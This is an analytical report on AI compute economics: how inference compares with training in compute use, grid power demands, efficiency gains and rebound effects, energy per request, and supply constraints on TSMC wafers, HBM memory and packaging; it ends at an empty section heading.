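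Unlike paid inference, free use adds cost without adding revenue, so a developer has to budget for it much as it does for research. If investors become cautious, demand for compute should fall less for paid inference than for research. If customers leave instead, the developer can use the idle chips for research, but only while someone is willing to pay for it. A forecast of total compute therefore needs assumptions about both funding and use, which are linked because revenue attracts investors.

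### Inference inside training

The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, many developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, even though no customer sees them.

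*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment, when a finished model answers users. Generating synthetic data is one example of inference during training. A developer can have a strong model write many proofs and programs, then test them and train the next model on the best ones. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3, and that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

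DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, took this much further. It started with a model that suggested moves, then improved its play by running the model thousands of times per move to search possible continuations. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to choose the better moves without the search, then repeated the cycle. The program played 29 million games in 40 days, so most of the runs of its model were inference. Ord thinks a similar process could speed up progress in language models, but he isn't sure it will work, and nobody had shown it working for them when he wrote.

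Inference during training needs more chips than you would expect from the number of operations alone. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which includes inference. At the middle of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations.

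Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the company's 2026 models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s. That fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about four days at 25% of peak speed, or in about eight days at 12.5%, the rate for reinforcement learning. Ten such models would occupy it for only 40 to 80 days, and Anthropic has added chips since. Kaplan's statement doesn't cover all of the models, so the largest Claude models may well have used more, as someone noted in reply to backslashN's post.

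Final training runs therefore seem to explain little of Anthropic's demand for compute. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Pretraining loss, the usual way to track training, measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect any skill the model gains from compute used afterwards.

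Reasoning models also blur the boundary between training and inference. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so a developer can get better answers by using more compute on each request instead of on training. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand.

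Using more inference in place of larger training runs is expensive for a widely used model. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, using ten times as much inference on every request would have added $18 billion a year, while making the final training runs three to ten times larger would have added $1 billion to $4.5 billion. The difference is smaller in practice, because larger training runs usually produce larger models, which cost more to run. But developers still have good reason to save long reasoning for hard problems, and Ord notes that they can spend 1,000 times more on a difficult math problem than on a simple question.

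Long reasoning can raise compute demand a lot even when only some requests use it. If one request in 20 takes 100 times the usual compute and the others stay the same, total compute rises almost sixfold. Inference could therefore grow fivefold in a year without any new users. Deloitte repeats an Nvidia estimate that long reasoning takes over 100 times the compute of a simple answer, though Nvidia profits from such demand and the multiple varies greatly by task.

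Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to measure the split between training and inference. Developers would log all their computing and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. They would count attempts made during reinforcement learning, tests of models and the company's own coding agents as internal inference, separate from customers' requests. They would also mark customer conversations that feed into later training, since that computation serves both inference and training.

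AI developers' internal use of compute could reverse the trend towards serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading developer will put about 35% of its compute into research experiments, 20% into generating synthetic data and 5% to 10% into running AI systems as researchers. Final training runs and outside customers would get smaller shares than before, though still over 20 times as much compute as in 2024. Inference would keep growing, but much of it would depend on the developer's research budget rather than on sales.

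### When the power is needed

Training and inference also put different demands on the grid. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step near their rated power for days or months. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), the hourly demand of such a run is steady, like that of a large factory. But the chips keep pausing to exchange results or save their progress, and the site's power can drop to 20% to 25% of its full level within seconds before jumping back.

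Demand for inference rises and falls with user activity over the day and the week. Wilkins and colleagues measured the power of chips running several language models and found that it closely tracks the number of requests in progress. They used this to build a simulator of a whole site's power demand, with a typical energy error below 5% for most of the set-ups they tested. They warn that planners who assume every chip draws its full rated power will overestimate how much power an inference site needs.

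The shift to inference eases a power shortage somewhat, because an operator can install more chips than its grid connection could supply at full power. If a site's chips together never exceed 75% of their combined rated power, a 100 MW connection can support chips rated at 133 MW in total. Training allows less of this because all the chips reach high power at the same time.

Demand for inference rises and falls over the day, which makes a power shortage worse. An inference site whose average load is 60% of its peak needs 1.67 GW of capacity to use as much energy in a year as a site that draws a steady 1 GW. Many people start using AI at the beginning of the working day, when homes and businesses also use a lot of electricity. Forecasts in terawatt-hours leave out these peaks, so they can understate how much a shift to inference strains the grid.

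Operators can even out demand by filling quiet hours with work that can wait, such as transcribing video, summarising documents or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. They can also send some requests to regions where demand is lower. But Mughees and colleagues point out that live requests generally can't wait, so inference is not necessarily more flexible than training. How much load developers would cut when the grid is strained depends on their contracts as well as the type of work.

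### Where the power is needed

The shift to inference could most clearly ease a shortage by giving developers more choice over where to put their chips. Chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, which is much easier within one campus. Google has trained models across several sites up to about 100 miles apart, but SemiAnalysis said in January that no other hyperscaler had done this at a comparable scale. Copies of a finished model can answer requests independently, so a developer can put them in separate buildings or on separate continents. Ord expects this to ease the problem of finding a large amount of power in one place.

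Bashir and colleagues describe training campuses of 300 MW to 10 GW, while typical inference installations today draw 10 to 30 MW. Installations that small can use local distribution lines and don't need their own high-voltage transmission connection. Spreading them out also restores some load diversity. Because customers don't all peak at once, the grid can serve them with less capacity than the sum of their individual peaks. For groups of homes, that sum is typically 1.4 to 3 times the actual combined peak. Inference sites in different time zones could offset one another in the same way, whereas the power draw of all the chips in a training run rises and falls together.

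Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, estimated how much electricity demand AI added near data centres by comparing those areas with similar places before and after major model releases. They then simulated this kind of dispersal by moving the inference part of that demand from large AI sites to smaller data centres that weren't yet doing AI work. The added demand in a given zone fell from 162 MW to 4 MW. When they instead simulated putting all of a company's training and inference at its largest site, the added electricity use near that site reached nearly 100 GWh.

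The first result is encouraging for congested places, but the 40-fold fall in one zone comes largely from moving load to other zones, which doesn't reduce the country's total demand. The smaller data centres would also need suitable chips, cooling and spare grid capacity. The estimates rest mainly on models released up to 2023, when AI used far less power. Because companies rarely disclose where and when they train, the researchers had to infer activity from release dates. They describe concentrating everything at one site as an extreme case. Dispersal could relieve a local shortage of grid connections, but not a national shortage of power plants.

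Developers may also choose not to disperse inference. OpenAI's products that use the most power take minutes to answer, so a few extra milliseconds of network delay make no difference to the user. OpenAI can therefore build far from cities, where power may be easier to get, but it can also keep inference on very large campuses, where pooling requests keeps more of the chips busy. Bashir and colleagues consider a mixture most likely, with urgent requests handled near users and heavier work in regional centres, so the relief would apply to only part of the load.

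### Chips designed for inference

Inference can also run on hardware unsuitable for training a leading model. Some inference chips need little or no high-bandwidth memory, which could relieve a shortage of chips even where electricity stays scarce. Deloitte estimated sales of chips designed for inference at over $20 billion in 2025 and expected at least $50 billion in 2026. It still expected general-purpose AI chips worth over $200 billion to do most of the computing, because long reasoning and reinforcement learning benefit from powerful processors with fast memory. Phones and laptops can handle simple requests such as summarising an email, but Deloitte expected almost all AI computing in 2026 to stay in data centres or on companies' own high-end servers.

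Specialised hardware doesn't necessarily reduce the power a site needs. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, designed for processing long prompts, uses cheaper graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, but a rack of them needs 370 kilowatts, almost three times as much as the version for training. Positron's servers use ordinary memory and less power, and the company says that modular data centres can start serving tokens in 90 to 120 days. That period begins once the operator has land and electricity, so modular data centres shorten construction but not the wait for a grid connection.

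## Whether efficiency gains can absorb the growth in use

Chips designed for inference are one of several ways to get more tokens from the same money and electricity. In principle, such improvements could cancel out the roughly tenfold annual growth in token use. Something similar happened between 2010 and 2018, when people used the internet far more but data centres' electricity use barely rose. This hasn't happened with AI so far. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

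### Where the gains come from

Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Energy efficiency improved at about the same rate.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the memory that a model's parameters take up and lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each and would fill 1,000 at 8 bits. In tests by SemiAnalysis, a GB300 served up to 65 times as many tokens as an H100 when both used 8-bit arithmetic, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit. The lower precision therefore increased the maximum gain about 1.5-fold. Developers can't halve the bits many more times, because going from 16 bits to 4 took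 two halvings and two more would leave a single bit per number.

Providers can also get more from their existing chips by changing how they serve requests. Batching, which uses each read of the model's parameters to serve many users at once, makes the largest difference. On Epoch AI's theoretical figures, a GB200 rack generates nearly 600 times as many tokens a second for 869 users as for one. Processing one group's input while generating another group's answers cuts the time to serve 869 users from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3. Having a small model predict several tokens ahead triples the speed of generation but doesn't speed up input processing, so the overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. These gains overlap because, for example, predicting ahead uses idle arithmetic capacity, and large batches leave less of it.

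Agents benefit most from the reuse of stored context. As a model processes its input, it saves intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token of the answer. An agent sends nearly the same text at every step, so a provider that keeps those results between steps can skip most of the processing.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300 chips for eight hours. When the chips stored context only in their own fast memory, they ran out of room, and 60% of their reading work went on text they had already processed. Adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that began receiving an answer within five seconds from 44% to 97%.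 WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows it at its best.

Better software alone can make a similar difference. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimised program served a DeepSeek model at three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same chips. This is also a vendor's result for one model, and it shows how much a common program could still be improved rather than how fast such programs improve each year.

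Changing the model can reduce the work further. A sparse model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 3.2% of its parameters per token, so it does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic that a model using all of them would need. The other parameters still take up memory, so the saving in chips is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. Developers can also train a smaller model to match an older, larger one.

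Better algorithms are a large part of why smaller models are good enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the training compute.

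The saving on inference is probably smaller. Developers who want to train a model as cheaply as possible usually increase its parameters and its training text together, so training compute rises with the square of the parameter count. If better algorithms cut both in equal proportion, a sixfold saving in training compute would make the model smaller by

√6 = 2.4

Each token would then take about 2.4 times less compute to produce. The reduction could be smaller if the progress comes mainly from better training data, or larger if developers train small models for longer than would minimize training compute. Some recent progress has come from models that reason at length, which take more compute to run.

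Prices reflect all these sources at once. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI has found no other transformative technology whose price fell as fast. But these figures also reflect better chips and changes in sellers' profit margins, so multiplying them by the growth in chip capacity would be wrong.

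### How the Inference Performance Index works

Analysts have mostly measured the world's AI capacity by chips' peak arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many tokens each kind of chip could serve on a fixed set of agent workloads, based on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed. The index's unit is the GB300, Nvidia's most recent widely sold chip when the index came out. By this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

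Memory explains much of the difference. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the stored context for a request with 128,000 tokens of input takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 31 such requests, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and needs only one copy of the parameters, so it has room for about 4,500 requests, or 62 per chip. Each GB300 can therefore keep about 16 times as many long requests in progress as each H100, even without counting its faster arithmetic.

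Two comparisons between similar chips support this explanation. The GB300 and the older GB200 have about the same 8-bit speed, but SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 served up to 2.83 times as many tokens from a large DeepSeek model. The GB300 has 50% more memory, which allowed the work to be divided more efficiently, and its 4-bit arithmetic is also 50% faster. The second comparison isolates the effect of the links between chips. Nvidia sells nearly the same processor in groups of eight and 72, and each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity on the index, according to Nexithon Technologies.

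A GB200 with its share of the server draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100. If a GB300 drew no more than that, 25 times the capacity per chip would mean about 17 times the capacity per watt. A separate benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports a similar gain on that benchmark, with the GB300 serving up to 20 times as many agents as the H100's generation.

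*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia tests in which the company's next-generation system, Vera Rubin, served up to 30 times as many agent tokens per megawatt as the GB300. Such a ratio depends heavily on the speed each user gets. In MLCommons benchmark results for Vera Rubin from November, a system handling 1,536 requests at once generated about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it generated only 804 a second, but each user got 161. If an older system can barely reach the faster speed, a comparison at that speed can give almost any ratio. The average gain across real workloads will be well below the maximum.

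### Tokens against capacity

Applying the index to chip sales changes the estimate of supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's estimate in May, for a model of fixed size, was 3.4-fold. If token use grows tenfold, the remaining gap is

10 / 4.6 = 2.2

The computing time needed for the average token on the same chips would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 2.2 each year to keep demand and capacity in balance. Smaller models could achieve this reduction if algorithmic progress makes them 2.4 times smaller. But most of the gains from better hardware are already counted in the 4.6 figure.

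| Source of extra capacity | Size | Already in the 4.6? |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, and faster ones | 2.6-fold a year | yes |
| More memory and better links between chips | about 1.8-fold a year | yes |
| 4-bit arithmetic | about 1.5-fold, once | probably, on chips that support it |
| Better serving software on the same chips | up to 3-fold or more in single tests | mostly not |
| Smaller models | perhaps 2.4-fold a year | no |
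| Moving chips from training to inference | perhaps 1.3-fold in a year | no |

Serving software is the hardest to classify. Li's estimate combines chip sales with the index's scores, so its growth rate comes from changes in the number and mix of chips. A program that doubles the output of old and new chips alike would raise the world's capacity without affecting that growth rate. The last row comes from the earlier example in which inference rose from 50% to 63% of a developer's compute in a year. That shift can't continue for long, because the developer would run out of research chips to move to inference.

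These figures suggest that, once efficiency gains are counted, capacity grows about as fast as demand. In the earlier example, demand starts at 30% of capacity and grows tenfold a year. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, demand reaches it in about 19 months, compared with 14 months at 3.5-fold growth. If the compute needed to run models also falls 2.4-fold each year, effective capacity grows about 11-fold a year and demand never reaches it. The difference between tenfold and 11-fold growth is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

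If use really grew tenfold, providers must already have made up the missing factor of 2.2, since recorded use can't exceed supply. Whether they can keep doing so depends on which models people choose, because an efficiency gain at fixed quality helps only when buyers accept that quality. Suppose last year's best capability becomes available for 1/3.5 of the computing, but some buyers always move to a new model that uses as much computing per token as the old one did. About three-quarters of all tokens would then have to come from the more efficient models to cut the average computing per token 2.2-fold. That is plausible for search summaries and customer service, but programmers have so far been keen to pay for the newest models.

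Balancing tokens and chips wouldn't keep electricity use level. The 2.6-fold growth in raw compute includes a large increase in the number of chips, and every extra chip needs power. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, the chips' electricity use grows by

2.6 / 1.4 = 1.9

On one estimate, computing capacity grew 4.6-fold while its power use grew 1.9-fold, so each token from a fixed model took about 2.5 times less energy. The true growth in power use may be lower, since electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If tokens grew tenfold a year, models would have to need 2.2 times less computing per token each year for that growth in capacity to be enough, and four times less for total electricity use to stay level. Efficiency gains could therefore come close to preventing a shortage of chips while AI's demand for power kept growing fast.

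### Energy per request

The amount of work in each request is growing at the same time. The IEA's 2026 estimates, reported by Our World in Data, are about 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an agent and about 50 for one with reasoning. These figures cover only the AI chips' electricity. If the chips account for 40% of a site's power, the site uses about 2.8 watt-hours for the standard request and 125 for the one with reasoning.

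A user who switches from a standard agent to one with reasoning uses about 45 times as much electricity. Better hardware cuts energy per token 2.5-fold a year, so it takes about four years to offset that one change. If models also shrink 2.4-fold a year, it takes about two years.

If reasoning requests rise from 1% to 10% of the total, the average energy per request rises from about 1.6 watt-hours to 6, nearly a fourfold increase with no additional users. Simple questions use so little energy that they hardly affect the total. Google estimated that its median Gemini text question used 0.24 watt-hours.

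Energy estimates for the same kind of request can differ tenfold. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a question with 75,000 words of input, or about 100,000 tokens, would use 40 watt-hours. Its 2026 figures for Kimi K2.6 on GB200 chips imply about 4 watt-hours for a slightly longer input, not counting cooling. Some of the difference comes from progress in chips and models, and some from different assumptions.

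### Why token counts are a poor measure of work

Agents inflate token counts by repeatedly sending the same text. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* uses logs of real coding sessions, in which the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 95% of the input came from stored context, so a typical request had fewer than about 7,100 new input tokens.

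A chatbot conversation might involve 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output. The coding request has 16 times as many tokens, but about 16% fewer go through the model than in the chatbot conversation.

| | Chat request | Coding agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted | 9,000 | about 142,500 |
| Tokens the model has to process | 9,000 | about 7,500 |

The coding request still needs more computing than the last row suggests, because the stored context occupies memory and the chip has to read it again for every token of output. But if a growing share of the world's tokens is stored text, a tenfold rise in tokens increases computing needs less than tenfold, so models don't have to become 2.2 times as efficient to keep up.

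Reuse also affects estimates of how many tokens the world's chips could serve. Epoch AI's calculation in May assumed that chips process all the input afresh for each request, so it found a capacity of only 500 million output tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of input. If 95% of that input were already in storage, the main limit would be how fast chips can read it. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second in theory and about 30% of that in practice. At 4.5 gigabytes per token, it could write about 39,000 tokens a second, and 48,000 racks could write nearly 2 billion, about four times the original estimate.

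According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the logs come from people who chose to share their sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They may use agents more heavily than most people. The median input is almost six times the 25,000-token average that Epoch AI cites for coding agents, so either one of the two samples is unusual or the way people use agents has changed quickly.

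Token counts can also hide growth in computing needs, because a token from a very large model can take many times as much computation as one from a small model. The counts do not reflect whether the work succeeded, either. An agent that fixes a bug after three failed attempts uses more tokens than one that fixes it on the first attempt, but the customer gets the same result. Agents served per megawatt is a better measure than tokens because it requires an acceptable speed for each user. Energy per completed task would be better still, but it is much harder to collect.

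### The rebound effect

Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, and people use more of it when the price falls. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose the cost of a unit of AI work falls by a factor f, sellers pass on the whole saving, and demand has a constant price elasticity e. Use then grows by f^e, and total spending changes by

f^e / f = f^(e − 1)

Spending rises only if e is greater than 1. If the number of chips needed per unit of work falls as fast as the price, the formula also gives the change in demand for chips. The formula gives these results for a tenfold fall in cost.

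| Elasticity of demand (e) | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | down 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | no change |
| 1.2 | 16 times as much | up 58% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

Market data give only a rough estimate of e. If the price cuts of November 2026 explained all the extra use that month, the elasticity would be about 1.2. In 2025, token use grew about tenfold while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew a little over fourfold, so the average price per token must have fallen by more than half. If that fall explained all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.5.

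Both calculations probably overstate the elasticity, e, because models improved and new customers arrived during the same periods, which would have raised demand even at an unchanged price. The true elasticity could easily be below 1. If so, efficiency would reduce spending, and better models or wider adoption would explain the growth. Elasticity is also likely to be higher over several years than over one month, since companies need time to build products around cheaper AI.

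Electricity use can rise even when the price elasticity of demand is below 1. Electricity is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so the price of an AI task can fall much faster than the energy it uses, for example because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. If the price of a task falls to a sixth, its energy use falls to a quarter and the elasticity is 0.9, people buy five times as many tasks and use 25% more electricity.

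When chips are scarce, a rebound can raise chip rents before it raises use. Software that lets a chip serve twice as many tokens makes the chip worth more to its renter, unless token prices fall by half. If the elasticity of demand for tokens is above 1, token prices would fall by less than half, and chip rents would rise. Efficiency gains on older chips may therefore have contributed to the rise in H100 rents in early 2026.

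### Electricity use to 2030

The IEA expects efficiency to offset only part of the growth in demand. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the fall in power use per AI task as faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. It still projects that data centre electricity use will roughly double by 2030, because more people are using AI and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading.

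| Type of data centre | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Other | 330 TWh | 480 TWh |
| All | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |

The total would be about 3% of the world's electricity, twice the share in 2025. AI-focused data centres account for two-thirds of the increase.

A tripling of electricity use leaves room for a much larger rise in AI use. If chips became only 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI-focused data centres could do about 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. If energy per token kept falling 2.5-fold a year, they could serve nearly 300 times as many tokens from the same model. That is growth of about threefold a year, so tenfold yearly growth in tokens would fit the projection only if changes to the models also cut energy per token more than threefold each year. The 2.5-fold rate may not last, because it includes large single steps such as the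 move from groups of eight chips to groups of 72.

The IEA also has a scenario with far higher demand and another with much faster efficiency gains. Our World in Data notes that forecasts differ most after 2030, because much of the demand before then depends on infrastructure that companies are already building.

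## How fast the supply of chips and memory can grow

Before an AI accelerator reaches a data centre, one factory makes the processor on a silicon wafer, another makes the memory, a packaging plant joins the two, and an assembler mounts the result in a rack. The slowest of these steps limits the output of finished machines.

### From wafer to rack

The supply of leading AI chips depends first on wafers, which come mostly from TSMC. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, the company raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

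Adding plants for an existing process is much faster. Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so this process matters most for AI over the next two years. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report by 张 with a transcript of TSMC's October call, gives the dates for four new plants.

| New 3-nanometre plant | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona | third quarter of 2027 |
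| Tainan, second new plant | first half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC announced the second Tainan plant in October, 15 to 20 months before it is due to open. Wei said the company used to stop adding capacity once a process had reached its target, but now keeps adding it because of demand. TSMC also expects capacity for its newer 2-nanometre process to more than double in 2027.

Until the first of these plants opens, extra 3-nanometre wafers have to come from existing plants. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines and running its plants harder. Its sales of 3-nanometre wafers, calculated from the shares of revenue it reports, rose by nearly 30% between the second and third quarters of 2026, with no new plant. Higher prices may explain some of that increase, and the company can convert each 5-nanometre line only once.

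Demand is rising as well. In October, Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. Agents add to demand because they need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the accelerators, and companies that also buy from TSMC make almost all of these CPUs.

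TSMC's suppliers are under strain too. In July, TSMC's finance chief expected no bottleneck in the company's expansion plans, but in October he said chip-making equipment was in tight supply, though he kept the budget unchanged.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They stack memory chips on top of one another, which fits more memory beside the processor. Each generation of accelerators needs more of it: an H100 has 80 gigabytes and a GB300 has 288. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each carried as much memory as a GB300, they would need

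5.9 million × 288 GB = 1.7 billion GB

The same number of H100s would have needed less than a third of that. Memory makers therefore have to expand quickly even if the number of accelerators barely grows. A new memory plant takes the same two to four years that CNAS gives for chip factories in general.

The packaging plant places processors and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. A lithography machine can print a single processor of at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing versions nine and 14 times that size. The nine-times version takes up 80% more area than the current package, so a plant that handles the same total area would turn out 44% fewer packages. Each would hold more computing power, but the total area a plant can handle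 has to grow faster than the number of packages it makes.

Packaging was still in short supply in July, according to the summary of TSMC's call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC's managers thought that rival packaging companies would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if some customers were short of packaging as well as wafers. Between 10% and 20% of TSMC's 2026 budget goes to packaging, testing and related work.

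The finished package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board with layers of an insulating film called ABF. In a question on the October call, a Citigroup analyst listed ABF, HBM and packaging among the things that could limit the supply of AI chips, and said lasers for network equipment were in short supply. An analyst's question is much weaker evidence of a shortage than a supplier refusing an order.

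The last step is assembling the chips into racks. If all of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips went into racks of 72, assemblers would have to build about 82,000 racks in a year, or 225 a day. This step has been getting faster. Epoch AI notes that in May 2025 CoreWeave reported taking about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by the end of that year it reported doing so "within weeks."

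TSMC also sent its own staff to check how construction and power supply were progressing at American data centres, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but TSMC would also suffer if it built plants for customers who couldn't power the chips. The visits suggest that a lack of power was not about to stop its largest customers from taking deliveries.

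### Memory prices and buyers outside AI

TSMC's refusals meant a real shortage of leading-edge wafers, but ordinary memory behaves more like a commodity. The three HBM makers also produce the memory in phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and they can shift factory space between the two. When AI companies buy more, the price rises until other buyers cut back.

Suppose the world makes 100 units of memory, of which AI uses 20. A year later, supply has grown 10% and AI companies want 40 units at almost any price. Everyone else has to make do with 70 units instead of 80. If the elasticity of their demand is 0.5, the price has to rise by

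(80 / 70)^(1/0.5) = 1.31, or 31%

The AI companies get everything they ordered, and nobody has to wait. But if AI demand doubles again to 80 units and supply grows another 10%, only 41 units remain for everyone else, and the price nearly triples. Unless the new plants open in time, memory could go from an expense to a serious constraint within two doublings of AI demand.

When memory prices rise, buyers outside AI cut back first because memory makes up a larger share of the cost of their products. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 processor at roughly $40,000. If memory went up by $10 a gigabyte, the B300's 288 gigabytes would cost an extra $2,880, or about 7% of the chip's price. The same increase would add $80 to the cost of a $250 phone with 8 gigabytes, or nearly a third of its price.

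TSMC has seen signs of this. In July and October, Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets, and in October he said this made the company cautious in its plans for 2027. He did not single out memory, but a Morgan Stanley analyst on the July call mentioned Samsung's "huge profit from memory business".

TSMC's revenue from digital consumer electronics fell 12% in the third quarter, while its revenue from smartphones rose 10%. TSMC's advanced chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers are less likely to notice an $80 price increase. High memory prices have affected AI companies too, and had already delayed some cloud projects by the spring.

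### The computing power sold each quarter

Together, these steps determine how much computing power reaches the market. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations and had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

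The surge of 2023 inflates longer averages. An older Epoch AI estimate, which counts from 2022, has total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow 119-fold in four years, compared with 39-fold at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. If the recent rate continues, a forecast based on the older average would be three times too high by the fourth year.

These figures are estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that chip designers mostly don't disclose how many chips they sell, though Nvidia has been the most open about it. Epoch AI has to work out the rest from revenue, prices and other evidence.

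Google designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom, which supplies them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google had moved to more powerful versions. If the world's sales in 2026 keep to the 2.5-fold trend, TPUs made up a little over a fifth of the quarter's total.

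Growth in a single quarter can mislead, since doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year. A longer record is more useful. According to Epoch AI's older sales data, about 609,000 TPUs, equivalent to 283,000 H100s, shipped in the last quarter of 2024.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs shipped | 609,000 | 800,000 | 1.3-fold |
| H100-equivalents | 283,000 | 2 million | 7-fold |
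| H100-equivalents per TPU | 0.46 | 2.5 | 5.4-fold |

Computing power grew about threefold a year while the number of chips hardly changed. Similarly, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's unit sales to rise only 31%, from 4.5 million in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. But those 5.9 million chips would have as much computing power as 23 million H100s, more than all the AI chips that every manufacturer had sold by the end of 2025.

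The supply of compute can grow faster than factory capacity because each new chip delivers more compute. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC expects its revenue to rise 44% in 2026, and about a third of that revenue is unrelated to data centres. Part of the gain per chip comes from better designs and denser circuits, which need no extra wafers. The rest comes from putting more silicon and memory in each package, which uses capacity that is already short.

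Broadcom's plans suggest that the trend can last at least another year. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If revenue doubles as predicted and chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar, the computing power Broadcom sells would grow 2.8-fold. Broadcom has an interest in sounding confident, but it has large orders to support its forecast.

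### From chips sold to chips running

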